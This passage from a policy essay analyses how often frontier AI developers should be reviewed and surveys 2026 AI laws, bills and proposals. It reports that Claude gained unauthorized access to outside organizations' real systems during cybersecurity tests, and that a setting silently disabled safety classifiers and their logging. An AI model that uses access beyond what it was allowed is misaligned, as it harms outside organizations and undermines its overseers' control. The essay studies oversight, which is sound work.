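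Even so, the table suggests that the review interval for a national laboratory would be too long for a frontier AI developer. Over the five years between a laboratory's formal reviews, the time horizon would grow about 100,000 times. Six months may also be too long. Cotra argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead, partly because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

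### Working out the best interval

More frequent reviews catch problems sooner but cost more. If each review costs *c* and overseers carry one out every *T* years, they spend *c*/*T* a year.

Problems arise at random at a rate of λ a year, and each causes harm at a rate of *h* a year until a review finds it. On average a problem begins halfway between two reviews, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 years. The expected harm is therefore λ*hT*/2 a year, and the total yearly cost is

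*c*/*T* + λ*hT*/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where a small change in *T* makes no difference to it, which means that −*c*/*T*² + λ*h*/2 = 0. Solving for *T* gives

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*h*).

Suppose a review costs $1 million, a problem arises every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and each problem does $16 million of harm for each year it goes unnoticed. The best interval between reviews is then √(2/8), or half a year.

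| Interval | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly harm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 year | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 20 | 20.2 |

In this example, an interval half or twice as long as the best one costs only a quarter more, so overseers don't need precise figures. An interval of five years costs about five times as much as the best one.

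If the harm rate quadruples to 64, the best interval only halves, from six months to three, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm rate. If the harm rate grew as fast as the time horizon, which nobody has shown, the best interval would halve every 7.2 months. Starting from six months, it would fall to about six and a half weeks after 14 months. METR's reviews of the August report took longer than six and a half weeks to appear. Cheaper reviews would also justify a shorter interval, so using AI to search records could help overseers keep up.

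### Reviews that miss the problem

The formula assumes that every review finds every problem. Suppose instead that each one has a chance *p* of finding it. The problem then lasts for *T*/2 until the first review, plus an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* further intervals. That adds up to

*T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

With this change, one can test Anthropic's reason for moving from a three-month review interval to a six-month one. Suppose a rushed review every three months has a 50% chance of finding a problem, and a more careful one every six months has an 80% chance. The average delay is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 years, or four and a half months, with the rushed reviews and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 years with the careful ones. If each review costs the same, the careful reviews find problems just as quickly at half the yearly cost. If the careful reviews had only a 60% chance, their average delay would be about seven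 months. Anthropic's decision may have been right, depending on how much the extra time improved the tests.

The calculation also assumes that each review gets a fresh chance to find the problem, which is often untrue. The setting that turned off the classifiers for Anthropic's contractors also stopped the system from logging the conversations it would have flagged. Reviewers could have checked the logs every week without finding the problem.

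A search can miss incidents even when people know what they are looking for. In July 2026 Anthropic checked about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have reached the internet by mistake. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. The search had missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case while assembling material for METR. The fourth case had happened in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

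Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The fourth case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, longer than the maximum interval between risk reports. Preparing for an outside review helped uncover it, probably because people had to look at the records differently. Overseers may therefore learn more by occasionally changing their methods than by repeating the same review more often.

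### Harm that cannot be undone

Recurring review works best for problems that do more damage the longer they last. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or has them stolen, can't get every copy back. A review a month later might explain what went wrong, but too late to prevent it.

In the formula, a problem like this causes all of its harm, *H*, at once. The expected loss is λ*H* a year whether overseers review the developer every week or every decade, unless they learn something that prevents the next case. So they need a gate before the act that could cause the harm, which, depending on the danger, might be releasing a model, publishing its weights or giving it access to sensitive systems inside the company.

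A gate like the one that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra comes too late for a model that could do irreversible harm while the developer's own staff are using it. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before internal deployment, which is a better time for a gate against this danger, but Anthropic runs the review itself.

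## Pre-release review, resident evaluators and expiry dates in AI law and proposals

Anthropic decides for itself whether a new model is safe enough for its own staff to use. A law could give that decision to someone outside the company, but as of early December 2026 hardly any law does. The laws in force mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report problems, and the stronger proposals are still bills or essays.

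### Government access before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that offers developers a way to show the government their most capable models early. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to design a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

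The arrangement is voluntary, so the order sets no penalty for a developer that declines, and it rules out using this part to create a licensing requirement. Only hacking ability determines whether a model is covered, so one that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the arrangement. A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

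Under this rule, the developer can release the model after 30 days even if the government's testers have not finished, whereas a medical device that needs FDA review stays off the market until the agency clears it. The time limit protects companies from slow officials, but it gives officials no extra time when a model turns out to be hard to test.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. These actions gave developers good reason to treat the voluntary framework as compulsory, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework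 by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Critics of the June order disagree about whether it gives the government too much power or too little. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks it provides a basis for a workable system but should have been mandatory. Congress could address both complaints by making the review compulsory and limiting what officials could do with it. In June, without such a law, the government had no binding right to examine a model before release, yet it could still take two models off the market.

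### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei wants Congress to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators stationed inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

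Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It is also delaying the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

A waiting period slows research by less than its own length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast. After a wait of *W* days, the developer is behind where it would otherwise have been by

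*W*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays research by less than five days and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. If the model would make research three times as fast, the 90-day wait delays it by 60 days. The rule therefore delays a developer most when its new model would speed up research most, which is when overseers have the strongest reason to want more time.

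Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the level of ability he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, but by the formula above they would delay development by only 28 days if each model made research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. Six waits of 90 days would delay it by about six months. Häggström wants development to stop, so the longer wait would not satisfy him either.

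The wait also has to be long enough for evaluators to do their work. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report came out more than three months after the date the report covered. A 14-day wait might give people already inside the company time for some quick tests, but not for a review like METR's, and even 90 days would be tight.

A legislature would also have to define "much stronger". A developer could train four models in a row, each 20% better than the last by some measure, and argue that none needed a wait, although the fourth would be about twice as good as the model that preceded the first. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait would prevent this, if someone could measure the improvement.

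### Recurring duties in California, New York and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, for managing catastrophic risks, and report on each new model when they release it. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks of using models inside the company. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out the law to matter for the rest of the country and abroad.

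New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write further rules, so some requirements can change without another legislative vote.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must comply with the act another way. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers.

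The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would add a federal version of these duties.

| | California | New York | European Union | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force | Starts January 2027 | In force | Bill |
| Main trigger | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for bigger companies |
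| Regular checks | Framework yearly, internal risks every three months | Framework yearly | Framework yearly, reports on top models about every six months | Framework and audit yearly, internal risks every three months, verifier's report every six months |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Overseer | Emergency services office and attorney general | Financial services department and attorney general | European Commission | Commerce Department, attorney general and licensed verifiers |
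| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation for each day it lasts |

The fines differ more than the duties. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue. The European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 3%. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, or about 0.7%. A large developer could easily afford California's fine, but it will probably obey the law anyway because breaking it would look bad.

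In California and New York, a developer that files honest reports on time can release a model even if the reports describe a high risk. The European Commission has more power, since it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

### The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The bill's main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they circulated a broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). That draft already included published frameworks, incident reports and outside verifiers licensed by a federal center for AI standards, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

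Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, and the House sent it to two committees, where it remained in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it does not pass by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start again.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts the heaviest duties on developers that over three years have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization with a license from the Commerce Department. The process would work as follows:

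1. The verifier examines the developer's safety plans and practices, including those for internal use, and reports at least every six months.
2. The report goes to the government and the developer at the same time.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems.
4. The verifier has another seven days to judge whether those fixes are adequate.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a version with secrets removed and sends its response to the government.

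If new evidence undermines an earlier favorable finding, the verifier has seven days to report it. Sending the report to the developer and the government at the same time is a good rule, because it prevents the developer from negotiating over the wording before the government sees it.

Supporters like the bill because it leaves testing methods out of the statute. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that verifiers can change their methods as models and best practices change. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues similarly and wants verifiers to compete. Under the bill, a verifier whose methods become obsolete would lose its license.

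The verifier has to apply the bill's test for acceptable risk reduction, which a model meets if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a developer expected a model to bring $2 trillion in benefits and saw a 1% chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $1 trillion and the model could pass. Though this test makes sense for many ordinary products, it is a poor fit when the company and its customers get most of the benefits while everyone bears the risk, and when the estimate of the benefits comes largely from the company.

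The system would also start slowly. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. That is about 18 months, even if a verifier got its license the day the rules came out. At the rate of growth METR measured, the time horizon of AI models would increase 32-fold in that time.

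The bill would also bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic risk reports, audits and incidents. Courts might have to decide whether the California and New York laws impose "new" obligations. If they do, states could lose their enforcement powers at once, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks.

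### Evaluators inside the company

A verifier that reports every six months sees a company much as an outside auditor does. Amodei also wants embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 and has since begun working with some embedded evaluators. This arrangement is the closest equivalent in AI so far to the NRC's resident inspectors.

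Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord that month, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says the accord encouraged steps across the industry similar to embedded evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarized its terms as telling companies to police themselves.

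To be useful, a resident evaluator would need access to models that customers never see, including versions without the usual safeguards. They would also need records of what AI agents do inside the company, plans for upcoming training runs, and permission to question staff without a manager present. An evaluator with this access might have noticed that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were not running on its contractors' platforms, but only if they had checked those platforms, which working on site does not guarantee.

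Critics worry about capture. AI evaluation is a small field, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient. AI overseers could rotate evaluators, as the NRC does with its resident inspectors, and bar them from joining the company for a year or two after they leave. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding, but each developer would still choose and pay its own verifier, so it could look for the most lenient one. A government office that assigned verifiers and paid them from a levy on all developers would remove most of that temptation.

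Under the bill, a lenient verifier would mainly risk losing its license. People harmed by a model generally could not sue the verifier that approved it unless they could prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. This immunity would probably make it easier to find organizations willing to do the work, since one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. It also means the Commerce Department would have to notice bad verifiers and act against them.

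Secrecy is a harder problem. A developer has good reasons to keep evaluators quiet about its training methods, and each extra person with access adds to the risk of theft or spying. But if evaluators can talk only to the company, the public benefits little from their presence. One answer is to let them report to the government without the company's permission, as the directors of the weapons laboratories report to the president. The government would then know more than the public, and its reaction would depend on who was in office. The FRONTIER Act would require a public version of each verifier's report but exempt the government's copies from freedom of information requests.

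Another objection is that rules like these help large companies at the expense of small ones. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics had already attacked what they called the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

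Fixed costs hurt small companies more. If verification cost $20 million a year, it would take a fifth of the budget of a company that spends $100 million, but only 0.6% of the budget of one that just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending test for very large developers. The bill deals with this by exempting the smaller company. A required wait before using the strongest models would restrict the leading developers most, so it would be an unlikely way for Anthropic to protect its lead. But even with small companies exempt, the leading companies can still afford the most lobbyists when officials write the detailed rules.

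### Expiry dates in AI laws and bills

Utah passed one of the first American AI laws with an expiry date. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which required some businesses to disclose when customers were dealing with AI, took effect on May 1, 2024, and was due to expire after a year. In their 2025 session, legislators extended it to July 1, 2027, and narrowed the disclosure duty so that it applied mainly when a customer asked or when the conversation involved sensitive matters such as health or money. Gersen hoped temporary laws would lead to roughly this kind of revision. But one year gave legislators little evidence, and they could have narrowed a permanent law just as easily.

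The Great American AI Act draft would have used an expiry date differently, blocking state laws on AI development for only three years. If Congress then did nothing, the states would have regained their powers, so companies that wanted one national standard would have had to persuade Congress that the federal rules were working. The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law have no expiry date, so companies would not need to make that case. If the federal rules became outdated, states could fill the gap only after Congress changed the law.

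Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill from September 2025, would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations. A waiver would last two years, and officials could renew it up to four times, for ten years in all. The regulation would apply again when the waiver ended, so a company would have to keep justifying its exemption. But the application stage would favor the company, because an agency that failed to answer in time would count as having no objection.

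The FRONTIER Act also puts expiry dates on suspension orders. The commerce secretary could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the suspension would also cover models trained largely on that model's outputs. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

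A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing and the secretary would have 30 more to decide, so the decision could come as late as day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. If the secretary missed the deadline, the provisional order would lapse, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it repeatedly, but only with a new written finding each time.

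These deadlines protect developers from an official who suspends a model for weak reasons and then never reconsiders. The June withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows why a company might want that protection. The bill would also stop officials from using other laws to restrict a model on the grounds of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a dangerous model could return to use unfixed because the secretary was busy. A safer version would keep the order in force until the developer showed that it had dealt with the danger, and let a court end the order if the secretary acted unreasonably.

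### Should the rule lapse or the permission?

In each of these laws and bills, the drafters had to decide what happens when nobody acts. Without renewal, a developer no longer has to follow a safety rule once it expires, but has to stop work once a permission to train or release a model expires.

The best argument for letting safety rules expire is that they age quickly. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After three years, a developer could build a model as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation models with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could bring such models back under the law. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider the threshold.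 It might also make a cautious legislature more willing to pass the law.

But outdated details are a reason to update a rule, and an expiry date ends the rule if the update fails. Companies that dislike the rule could end it by getting the renewal vote blocked. In 2023, a single senator blocked such a vote, and the security program for chemical plants expired. Drafters could put the expiry date on the details instead. For example, the threshold could fall by a set amount each year unless officials published a reason to keep it. If officials did nothing, the most capable models would stay under the law, and a separate spending test could still exempt small companies.

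The case for letting permissions expire is that the developer has most of the evidence and wants the work to continue, so a deadline gives it a strong incentive to produce that evidence. Expiry would also subject AI companies to something like the yearly budget vote that public programs face.

The obvious objection to making Congress vote each year to let frontier AI development continue is that a dispute over an unrelated appointment could halt all of it, including safety research. The lapse of Section 702 showed that such disputes happen. More likely, Congress would find a general halt so disruptive that it would renew the permission every year with little scrutiny, as legislatures do with armies.

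How much a permission covers therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that nobody makes a decision in time. Let π be the chance that the work is too dangerous to continue, *H* the harm if it continues anyway, and *B* the benefit lost if safe work stops. Stopping is the better default when

π > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If holding back one model for three months would cost $5 billion and wrongly releasing it would cost $500 billion, stopping is better whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. If the permission covered every developer for a year, and stopping them all would cost $500 billion, the chance would have to be above 50%, or above a third if the harm were twice as large. These figures are invented, but they show why an overseer can defend a stop by default much more easily for one risky model than for a whole industry.

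The permission should also come from a regulator rather than the legislature. Congress would vote once to set up the system, so a later deadlock there would not stop anyone's work. A slow or hostile regulator could still stop it, so developers would need a deadline for the regulator's decisions and a court that could enforce it.

The FRONTIER Act contains a weak form of expiring permission. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would have to file a disclosure statement every year to develop or operate a frontier model. But the statement only has to give details such as the company's owners, offices and contacts. Officials could not reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous, and the daily fine for not having one would total $3.65 million over a year. Congress could strengthen the permission by requiring the statement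 to include a recent favorable finding from the verifier.

Even then, a developer that applied for renewal on time could probably keep working while officials considered the application, just as the Indian Point reactor kept running during its renewal review. Congress could write an exception to this rule for AI, or it could require a separate permit for each large training run and for each new model's internal use, so that a developer could not rely on an old permit while waiting for a new one.
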